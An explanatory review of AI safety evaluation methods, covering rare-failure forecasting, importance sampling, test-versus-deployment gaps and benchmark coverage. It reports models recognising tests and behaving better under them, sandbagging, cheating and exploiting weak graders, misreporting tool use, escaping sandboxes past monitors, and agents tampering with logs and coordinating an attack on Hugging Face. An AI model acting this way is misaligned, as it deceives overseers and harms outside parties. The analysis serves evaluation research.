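Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing no such query, while 100,000 queries in use would almost certainly contain several. If the test contains none, its top ten scores would all come from ordinary queries, and the forecast could be badly wrong even if the line were very straight.

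Schwarzer and Niekum also looked at the tails in WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored prompts or replies on several measures, including reply length, toxicity, and how likely a small model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. They then used samples of 5,000 conversations to forecast the highest score among 50,000. On a scale where a straight tail would rise by 2.3, the built-in bias should have made forecasts about 0.8 too high on average. The average forecast was actually between 0.66 too low and 2.46 too high, depending on the measure. A correction that works for one kind of failure could therefore make forecasts of another kind worse.

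Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the formula. They fine-tune it to reduce the gap between the forecast and what happens on a larger set of queries, so that its tail is easier to extrapolate. At first, models often became predictable by getting worse on many queries, so they blocked training changes that would raise the risk.

They tested this method on a game in which a model must keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained about three. With a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the method reduced the typical error in forecasting the worst prompt from a factor of roughly 57 to a factor of less than two. Training the model directly to keep the secret made it about as safe as this method did, but improved the forecasts less and changed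 the model's behaviour in ordinary conversations far more.

With the larger Qwen3-8B, the error fell only from about 12-fold to 9-fold, in just three runs. The training data also contained attacks of the same kind, aimed at other passwords. A developer who already has examples of a rare failure can use this method to forecast it more reliably, but the experiment doesn't show that the method would help with a failure missing from the training data.

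### Sampling rare outputs on purpose

All these forecasts need elicitation probabilities, which are expensive to estimate by asking the same question thousands of times. Importance sampling is a cheaper way. Testers make an altered version of the model that misbehaves often, sample replies from it, and give each reply a weight to correct for the alteration:

estimate = average of [(probability of the reply under the real model ÷ its probability under the altered model) × *h*]

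Here *h* is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one. Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the altered model does so half the time, so that each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely from the altered model. Among 500 replies from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, and each counts as 1/5,000 of a reply. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the real model's rate of one in 10,000. If testers instead sampled 500 replies from the real model, they would see no harmful replies about 95% of the time.

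Angell and colleagues make the altered model by partly removing an internal pattern of activity associated with refusing. They can keep the replies realistic by mixing its predictions with the real model's, or by letting the real model take over after the first few words. On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all their experiments, including some on flattery and made-up facts, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

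The ordinary estimates they used as a check are uncertain, since ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The researchers also left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harm, so nothing confirms their smallest estimates, one of which is five in a trillion. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the altered model also has to cover all the ways the real model can fail. If it rarely produces one type of harmful reply that the real model sometimes gives, the estimate will probably be too low, and the samples may contain no sign of the problem.

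Physicists at the University of Nottingham have studied much rarer outputs in a much simpler model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) measured how often TinyStories-8M, which writes children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read. They start with one story, cut it at a random point, and have the model write a new ending. They always keep the new ending if it makes the text harder to read, and sometimes keep it if it makes the text easier. They repeat this many times, varying the strength of the preference for harder text, and then correct for that preference to calculate the model's original probabilities.

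*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* used about 8 million generations to study outputs that should occur once in a hundred trillion samples, according to its lay summary. Ordinary sampling would need over ten million times as many generations to find one, on average. Some of the extreme outputs were nonsense not found in any children's book, including a story about an animal called Trurururu that turned into "ru" repeated dozens of times.

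The estimates for the rarest outputs are rough. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some of these estimates changed by nearly their own size, and they claim only that the results are likely to be of the right order of magnitude. Their main analysis also covers only one prompt. The method can move gradually towards extreme text because readability comes in degrees. Harm is often closer to yes or no, so testers would need a substitute score that rises as a reply gets closer to being harmful. But the basic method needs only the model's replies, so outside evaluators could use it without access to the weights, which Angell and colleagues' method requires.

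### Different queries and adaptive attackers

The probability that a model will help with one harmful request is a poor predictor of whether it will help with similar requests, even when that probability is known precisely. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of helping with a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance of helping with one of the rewordings.

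Using 30% of the rewordings, they reliably predicted the worst probability among the other 70%. But the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and contained rewordings of the same requests, so the result is good evidence that the estimates are consistent but weak evidence that they would hold for new topics or far more queries.

Jones and colleagues likewise drew their test and deployment queries from the same source and considered only attackers who don't adapt. A real attacker might try 25 wordings, keep the best, and post it on a forum for thousands of people to copy. Because the forecast treats each query as a new draw from the same pool, it can greatly underestimate the risk when people search for good attacks and share them. A developer could treat the attacker's whole procedure, such as picking the best of 25 rewordings, as one draw, but would still have to guess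 which procedure attackers will use.

Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent queries and refit the line as people's behaviour changes. That would help with gradual changes, but probably not with a new jailbreak that works the first time someone uses it.

### Whether a forecast is an absolute claim

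A forecast such as "the worst of the next million queries will have a 5% chance of producing this behaviour" is an absolute claim, but it comes without a confidence level. Jones and colleagues give single estimates and leave uncertainty ranges for later work.

The forecast also rests on a stronger assumption than the rule of three. Both need test queries that represent those in use, but the forecast also needs the tail to keep the same shape beyond the range tested. A forecast is therefore better at warning of danger than at showing that a system is safe. If it is high, the developer can look for the dangerous queries and may find them. But a low forecast could mean either that the risk is low or that the test missed the worst kind of query.

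A developer could check the method using real queries from a limited release. It could take 10,000 of them, forecast the worst elicitation probability among the next 10 million, and publish an upper limit with 95% confidence before seeing those queries. Later, it could rerun the new queries that seemed most dangerous, along with a random sample of the rest in case the selection missed something. After 100 such forecasts for different models and behaviours, about 95 of the limits should have held. If far fewer did, the developer would know how much to raise them. It would need to examine the failed forecasts closely, because a method that is right about spam and bad medical advice but wrong whenever a new jailbreak appears would be least reliable against determined attackers.

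## Whether behaviour under test carries over to deployment

A clean result places no limit on the harm rate in use unless the developer adds an assumption that links test requests to real ones, and running more trials doesn't remove the need for one. For example:

- *Test:* 10,000 requests in English get no harmful replies, so the harm rate for such requests is probably below 3 in 10,000.
- *Use:* one request in five is in Welsh, and the model answers half of those harmfully, so the overall harm rate is at least 1 in 10.

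One way to link test results to deployment is to assume that no kind of request is more than, say, 20 times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most 20 times the rate in the test, so 3 in 10,000 becomes at most 60 in 10,000. The assumption fails for the Welsh requests because the test contained none of them. Kaur makes the general point that harm could be confined to requests that hardly ever appear in a test but make up nearly all of real use.

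The model also has to treat a request in a test as it would treat the same request from a real user, but it may respond differently if it can tell the two apart.

### Test requests and real requests

Kaur compared the harmful requests in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 when compared by their words and 0.19 when compared by a small language model's representation of their meaning. The averages between the benchmarks and the real queries were only 0.057 and 0.055. On other measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so a good score on both would still be weak evidence about ordinary use.

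This isn't very surprising, since people who want help with a cover letter write very differently from people who want help with a bomb. Kaur also points out that the real queries came from ordinary users, not attackers. A benchmark of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks.

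Attacks also vary with who the attackers are and how hard they try. In early 2025 Anthropic published results from two trials of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples that follow a written list of allowed and forbidden content. In the first trial, a bounty programme, participants spent more than 3,000 hours on attacks without finding a universal jailbreak. In the second, a public online challenge, someone found one within about a week.

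The first system was a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests to be practical, and the second was a revised version that refused many fewer, so the second result doesn't refute the first. But anyone who had read the first result as evidence about Anthropic's classifiers in general would have been too optimistic about the next version.

Later trials suggest that safeguards have become much harder to break, though not unbreakable. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, about AISI's findings up to late 2025, says that testers found some way around every system's safeguards. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. In 2026, FAR.AI failed to find one for Claude Fable 5. These results are useful, but they apply only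 to the amount of effort the testers made, and real attackers may make more.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfect copy of real requests wouldn't be enough to show how a model behaves in deployment if the model recognised the requests as copies. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts that resembled real use.

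Evaluation awareness has since become very common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in tests before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. OpenAI covers the problem in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones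 in a few months.

A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is one, or reach that conclusion without acting on it. But if a model does behave differently when it recognises a test, a test of its behaviour can be nearly worthless. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 96% of tests, it has about a 67% chance of getting through 100 trials without misbehaving. Once deployed, it would misbehave in 10% of similar situations.

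Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes tests of ability unreliable in a similar way. If a model fails an easy hacking task on purpose, its developer may wrongly conclude that a hard one is far beyond it. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but at the end of 2025 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

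Sandbagging may be easier to deal with than a model behaving differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. Testers can train a model on a task until it shows what it can do, but they can't use training to find out how it behaves when it thinks it isn't being tested, because the training might change that behaviour.

Testers can look for suspicion in a model's written reasoning, but this method is getting less reliable. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the figure was at most about six minutes. A model that can do this much silently doesn't need to write down that it suspects a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes evidence from inside Claude Mythos Preview that the model recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour without leaving any trace in its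 written reasoning. The same post says that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

### What happens when awareness changes

Researchers can test directly whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by altering an internal pattern of activity, a technique called steering. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content, the model talked much less about being tested and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. It could also mean that a model with a weaker sense of what is suspicious makes worse decisions, even in situations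 it knows are real.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), researchers steered a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, along the direction that separates tests from deployment. Its behaviour changed on three unrelated tasks. Random changes of the same size reproduced none of these effects, which helps to rule out that any disturbance would have caused them. However, the steering also made the model somewhat less accurate in general, and the results may not hold for leading models.

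Telling a model that it is not being tested sometimes works better than steering it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker when it takes a situation to be a test, so the model serves as a kind of positive control. Telling this model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can test a model that is already in use.

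A model's behaviour may depend more on what kind of test it suspects than on whether it suspects one. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sorted the suspicions that the open model Qwen3-32B wrote down by the kind of test it described. When it wrote that its ability to follow instructions was being tested, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that its limits were being tested. They also wrote openings for the model's reasoning themselves, and 10 of the 11 shifted compliance in the direction they had predicted. A developer who halved how often a model mentions being tested could therefore remove mostly the suspicions that made it more compliant and leave those that made it behave well.

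Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation improved its results substantially if that purpose was correct and worsened them if it was wrong.

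They also found that all six models they studied did worse in the safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. An agent that thinks it is taking a test of speed or persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use. So evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look safer than it is, and a developer can't correct for it just by assuming a higher true harm rate.

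A model may also misbehave because it thinks that nothing in the test is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated in simulation the AISI hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly decides a situation isn't real can make the same mistake in deployment. A model's belief that it is being tested is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a clean result than to dismiss a failure.

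### When the newer model is better at spotting tests

Comparisons between models can also mislead if behaviour under test differs from behaviour in deployment. A newer model that recognises tests more often, or changes its behaviour more when it does, could look safer than an older one without being safer.

Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 may be an example. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice gave both models a task that was easy to cheat on, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

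| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.2's rate as a share of Fable 5.1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated without the line | 57% | 34% | 60% |
| Cheated with the line | 53% | 7% | 13% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than the old model in both conditions, so the ranking held. But someone who tested only with the line would conclude that it cheats about an eighth as often as the old model, when without the line it cheats more than half as often. The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. On a wider set of staged opportunities to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. The post suggests that outside such traps the two models lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about equally, so Fable 5.2's advantage may appear mostly in tests.

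The same doubt applies to the sandbox figures of 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Suppose both models reached outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios they took to be real and in none of those they recognised as tests. If Mythos 5 recognised none of the scenarios as tests and Mythos 5.2 recognised 92%, the results would be 39% and 3.1%. Nothing shows that this happened, and better training is at least as plausible an explanation. But a recognition rate of 92% is not absurd, given AISI's figure of 96% from a different test.

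AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model when they investigated the July incident, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In separate tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 didn't seem to share the tendency. AISI cautioned that evaluation awareness may have affected these results too.

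Researchers could check a comparison between models by running every test in two versions, one as obviously artificial as possible and one as realistic as possible. If the difference between the models stayed about the same, awareness of being tested would be an unlikely explanation for it.

### Tests built from real conversations

Developers could avoid much of the problem by testing a new model on real conversations that people had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They removed identifying details from ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off just after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, the researchers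 used the same grader on real traffic to see how accurate their forecasts had been.

The simulated conversations hardly looked like tests. The researchers compared three measures of evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 across real use, simulated use and tests for scheming (secretly working against its overseers).

| Measure | Real use | Simulated use | Scheming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, when asked, calls the transcript a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% |
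| The model's reasoning mentions that it is under evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how somebody will oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% |

Ordinary tests of ability were almost as easy to spot as the scheming tests, often because of their format. The 5% of real conversations that looked like tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

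The forecasts were fairly good. Across 60 of them, covering three releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The correlation overstates how good the forecasts were, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Simply repeating the old model's rates would probably give a high correlation too.

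For GPT-5.4, that simple forecast did about as well as the simulation, which was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. The simulation was more useful when rates had changed, and was more accurate for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which earlier models had handled badly, covers only forbidden content. Where the two methods could be compared on changes of at least that size, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times out of 13, and the difficult prompts seven times.

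The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can probably fix them, but nobody would have known before the release which forecast was far off.

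A match between forecast and observation is weaker evidence than it seems when the same grader produces both. If the grader misses nine out of ten clever deceptions both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. Human checks of a random sample of real replies would help. The researchers froze their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated their method after the model came out.

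The study left out business customers, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, because an unreleased model can't safely send real emails or change real files. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, a judge picked the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%. The judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might notice what it missed.

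Outsiders can use the method with public data, though less accurately. Forecasts based on WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time.

### Staged release and monitoring

Old conversations can't show how people will use abilities that the old model didn't have. To learn that, a developer has to let some people use the new model. Releasing it in stages lets the developer check the assumption about real requests, at least for the people in the first stage.

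After incidents during internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused that use, rebuilt the safeguards, and made new tests from the failures it had seen. OpenAI found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This is encouraging, but the tests came from failures that had already happened, and the company also changed the monitoring and the model.

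The first users aren't a random sample of later ones. Employees rarely try to steal from their own company, and criminals may not get access until the last stage. A developer could partly allow for this by hiring people to attack the system at every stage and tracking how the mix of requests changes. If one request in 10,000 is an attack in the first stage and one in 500 in the next, attacks have become 20 times as common, and the harm rate measured in the first stage may be badly out of date.

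Deployment experience is also evidence of safety only if somebody would notice the harm. METR relied partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, which is reasonable evidence against failures that are hard to miss. Monitoring for subtler failures may be getting harder. Testers told models to escape from AISI's weakest simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. But if a monitor misses 45% of escape attempts, a developer can't treat a month without alarms as proof that nothing went wrong.

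### How close a match would be enough

A test can be useful even if its harm rate differs from the rate in deployment. If it reliably showed half the real rate, developers could double the result. They can't correct for the difference if the ratio changes from one model to the next without anyone knowing. The best evidence that a test predicts deployment would be forecasts that a developer published before each of a long series of releases, checked against real rates that outsiders measured with a different grader. If the real rates stayed between, say, half and twice the forecasts for 20 releases, including some models that were much better than their predecessors at spotting tests, it would be reasonable to trust the next forecast for the same kinds of harm.

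Until then, developers need a safety margin based on past errors. If a company will tolerate one case of some harm in 100,000 replies and wants to allow for another 21-fold error, it needs to forecast a rate below one in 2.1 million. By the rule of three, that takes about 6.3 million simulated replies with no failures, which is a lot but possible for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

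This approach suits harms that are fairly common and that a developer can correct, such as false claims to have searched the web. It is harder to justify for dangerous medical advice, where each failure that improves the next forecast may also injure someone. A developer could start with a small group and have doctors check the replies before users see them.

Waiting for real data is unacceptable when a model might help someone build a biological weapon or copy itself out of its developer's control, because the first case could be the disaster. Simulation doesn't solve this, since a million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Developers could check how well tests predict milder harms of the same kind, such as attempts to get forbidden but less dangerous chemistry information past the filters. A good match would be some reassurance, but a model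 or an attacker might behave differently when the stakes are higher. Limiting what the model can reach and who can use it is safer, because less then depends on whether the test was right.

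## Whether evaluators can account for failures they have not thought of

When OpenAI tested models on simulated conversations, its grader checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. However good the forecasts for those 20 were, they did not cover any other kind. Any evaluation has this limit because somebody has to decide what to look for, so it can miss ways of causing harm that the evaluators did not think of.

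Unlisted failures are most damaging to absolute claims, because

total risk = risk from listed failures + risk from unlisted failures

and the tests measure only the first term. Suppose a developer will tolerate one serious incident a year and shows that listed failures cause at most 0.2. The total is tolerable only if unlisted failures cause at most 0.8, and the test results contain no information about that. Ten times as much testing might bring the 0.2 down to 0.02, which would hardly help.

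A comparison can avoid the problem if both systems have the same unlisted failures. Suppose listed failures cause four incidents a year with an old model and one with a new model, while unlisted failures cause two with either. The developer can know that the new model causes three fewer incidents a year without knowing about the unlisted failures. The ratio will be wrong, though, as it is when a scorer adds the same error to both models' scores. The new model causes a quarter as many incidents from listed failures, but half as many in total.

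This works for a small update, but not when the new model can do things the old one couldn't. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) compare GPT-5 with GPT-2 as an extreme example. GPT-5 is far more capable, but people may judge it less safe because it can produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't. Someone listing possible failures for GPT-2 would have had little reason to include weapon design. If new abilities raised the unlisted incidents in the earlier example from two a year to ten, the new model would cause 11 incidents a year and the old one six, even though the new model would still do better on every test.

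A model's relevant abilities and tendencies might also change suddenly with scale, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August argument. Mowshowitz shares this concern, arguing that a model clever enough to understand the downsides of misbehaving might wait until it was likely to succeed, which could be well after it first became capable of misbehaving. If so, the good behaviour of earlier models would be weak evidence about the first model with a good chance of getting away with misbehaviour.

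### What 210 benchmarks look for

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks. They recorded which risks each one covers, how it turns results into a measure of risk, and how well that measure relates to real-world harm. They classified the risks using the Rumsfeld matrix, which sorts risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

| Category | What the benchmarks look for | Number | Example |
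|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Familiar failures, using fixed triggers | 170 (81%) | A set list of jailbreaks |
| Known unknowns | New forms of a familiar failure | 33 (16%) | An automated search for new jailbreaks |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that other researchers have documented but safety testers mostly ignore | 5 (2%) | Errors on data unlike the training data |
| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody foresaw | 2 (1%) | Herd behaviour among interacting models |

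The researchers sorted the benchmarks by hand and say the exact counts are only indicative. The last row was also bound to contain few benchmarks, since a failure stops being unforeseen once somebody writes a test for it. One of its two benchmarks partly avoids this problem by having a language model write the tests. The review covers only benchmarks, and red teams and incident investigators look for surprises too, so it doesn't show that 81% of all safety work concerns familiar risks. It does suggest that a developer who publishes good benchmark scores has mostly shown that a model avoids familiar failures. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks explicitly describe their blind spots.

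Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, three of which are about finding more kinds of failure. They say benchmark designers should state what they leave out, invest in open-ended searches, and treat well-known machine-learning problems as safety problems. The open-ended searches could include programs that keep mutating prompts, experiments with groups of interacting models, and websites where outsiders can submit failures they find.

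Several others come from safety engineering, where risk depends on severity as well as likelihood. Some 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues recommend basing severity scales on something outside the benchmark, as doctors do with the Abbreviated Injury Scale. They also want designers to take into account how often people make each kind of request:

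exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm requests and 84.8% of its sexual ones. In real conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of all requests and sexual ones 5.93%. If we multiply each share by the fraction of such requests the model didn't refuse, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 requests of all kinds, and with a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) The estimate assumes that the model treats real requests like those in the benchmark, but it shows how a model with fairly similar refusal rates for two kinds of request can comply with one about 800 times as often as the other.

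Nobody can do this calculation for an unlisted failure, because it has no measured refusal rate and its share of requests is unknown. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in use, then adding a safety margin for gaps in coverage. Engineers similarly design bridges to carry several times their expected load, but they have a long record of how steel and bridges fail. AI developers have no comparable record, so one expert could reasonably multiply the measured risk by three and another by 300.

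The remaining recommendations are mostly about good measurement. Designers should define each harm precisely, record the exact version of every model and judge, draw on real conversations, and keep revising the benchmark with help from the people it is meant to protect. The last two could reveal unlisted failures, because users sometimes encounter harms that the designers did not anticipate.

### Anthropic's term for harm outside its list

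Anthropic's August Risk Report covers eight pathways to catastrophe and has a separate term for the risk that naturally emerging misalignment causes harm in some other way. No test measures this risk. Anthropic judges it to be low, essentially because its staff thought carefully about what could go wrong and found no other pathway that would change the conclusion.

There is a decent case for this judgement. The pathways are broad enough that a model with an unforeseen plan for a catastrophe would probably have to follow at least one of them, for example by running undetected inside the company. Some of Anthropic's safeguards are also general. Mowshowitz says its monitors look for serious deception, weakened security, sabotage and attempts to avoid observation, as well as anything that contributes to the eight pathways.

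The list has also had some scrutiny. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the pilot report on sabotage risk with two reviews, one internal and one by METR. The pilot listed nine pathways, and the list was about the same length a year later. If well-informed people keep looking for new pathways and don't find any, that is some evidence that few remain.

Mowshowitz thinks the list is useful and necessary but not enough for Anthropic's purpose, because ruling out eight pathways doesn't rule out the rest. He compares the problem to testing a machine-learning system, where researchers hold back some data to see how the system handles examples it wasn't trained on. Anthropic has thought hard about how to deal with its eight pathways, so its success with those may be weak evidence of how it would deal with one it didn't expect. Bowman called the pilot's nine pathways "representative",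 but the argument works only if they also represent the pathways nobody thought of.

Anthropic could get better evidence by asking outsiders to write new pathways and hiding them from the people who design its safeguards. This would measure how well the safeguards work against pathways their designers haven't seen, though the result would be modest. Even if the safeguards stopped eight out of eight hidden pathways, they could still fail against up to 31% of similar pathways, at 95% confidence.

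It could also ask two teams to list pathways separately and then count the overlap. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. If one team lists eight pathways, the other lists ten, and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 10 ÷ 5 = 16. The teams have found 13 between them, so about three are missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams read the same papers and think of the same things, which is likely in a small field. Fraud investigators or nuclear inspectors might therefore make a better second team than more AI researchers.

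Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's threat model mainly covers intentional harm, whereas a model may do great damage as a side effect of pursuing something else. Monitors that look for sabotage could miss such damage. He suggests they should also flag anything they can't explain, and that every output, however harmless it looks, should have some chance of review.

Random review can catch failures that nobody predicted. If reviewers read one output in 1,000, a failure that happens 3,000 times has a 95% chance of appearing in their sample, though they still have to recognise it. Anthropic already samples about 0.02% of all traffic, though not consistently. At that rate, a failure would have to happen about 15,000 times for the same chance of being sampled. Random review could therefore find widespread bad behaviour, but it can't be relied on to catch a single disastrous act.

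### Failures outside the test plans

Better model tests would not have caught the failure that left 133 million contractor exchanges without bioweapon filters. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected a system that about 50,000 people used to give feedback on Anthropic's models. A flag meant only for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging. Outside vendors vetted the workers, and many of those vendors had no screening that could stop even the less capable kind of attacker in Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors before April 2026.

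Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts: 757 from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap very probably hadn't raised the risk in the real world, but it now thought it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind existed.

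The filters may have worked as well as the tests indicated. Suppose a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000 but is switched off for 1% of them. About 1.1% of dangerous requests then get through, 11 times as many as the test suggests. Improving the filter until it misses only one in a million would reduce this to just over 1%. To find such a gap, a developer has to test the whole system, for example by setting the filters to block a harmless phrase and then sending that phrase through every route to the model. This test only covers routes that somebody remembers, and Anthropic had not considered the feedback system as a source of risk in its February report.

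A few contractors exploited another problem with the same system to get access to models outside their assigned work, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic closed the gap on the day it confirmed this, but it had learned of the problem from an outside tip.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a different sort of failure because it involved many agents acting together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated it. OpenAI's agents were working on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked on the whole benchmark, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about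 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A test of one agent in one sandbox might never reveal that a cheat can spread between agents. Suppose each agent working alone has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering a cheat. A single test run will almost certainly miss it, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one of 1,200 agents will find it. In separate sandboxes, one or two agents would then cheat, but if the agents share a message board, all 1,200 can. Counting their results as 1,200 independent trials would then greatly overstate the evidence. Few benchmarks could have detected the problem, since Yu and colleagues found that 68% rely on a single exchange with an isolated model.

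Evaluators had thought of models cheating on tests and of models escaping from sandboxes, but they apparently hadn't planned for the combination, in which hundreds of agents attacked an outside company over a benchmark. Evaluators can therefore list every part of a failure and still miss how the parts could combine.

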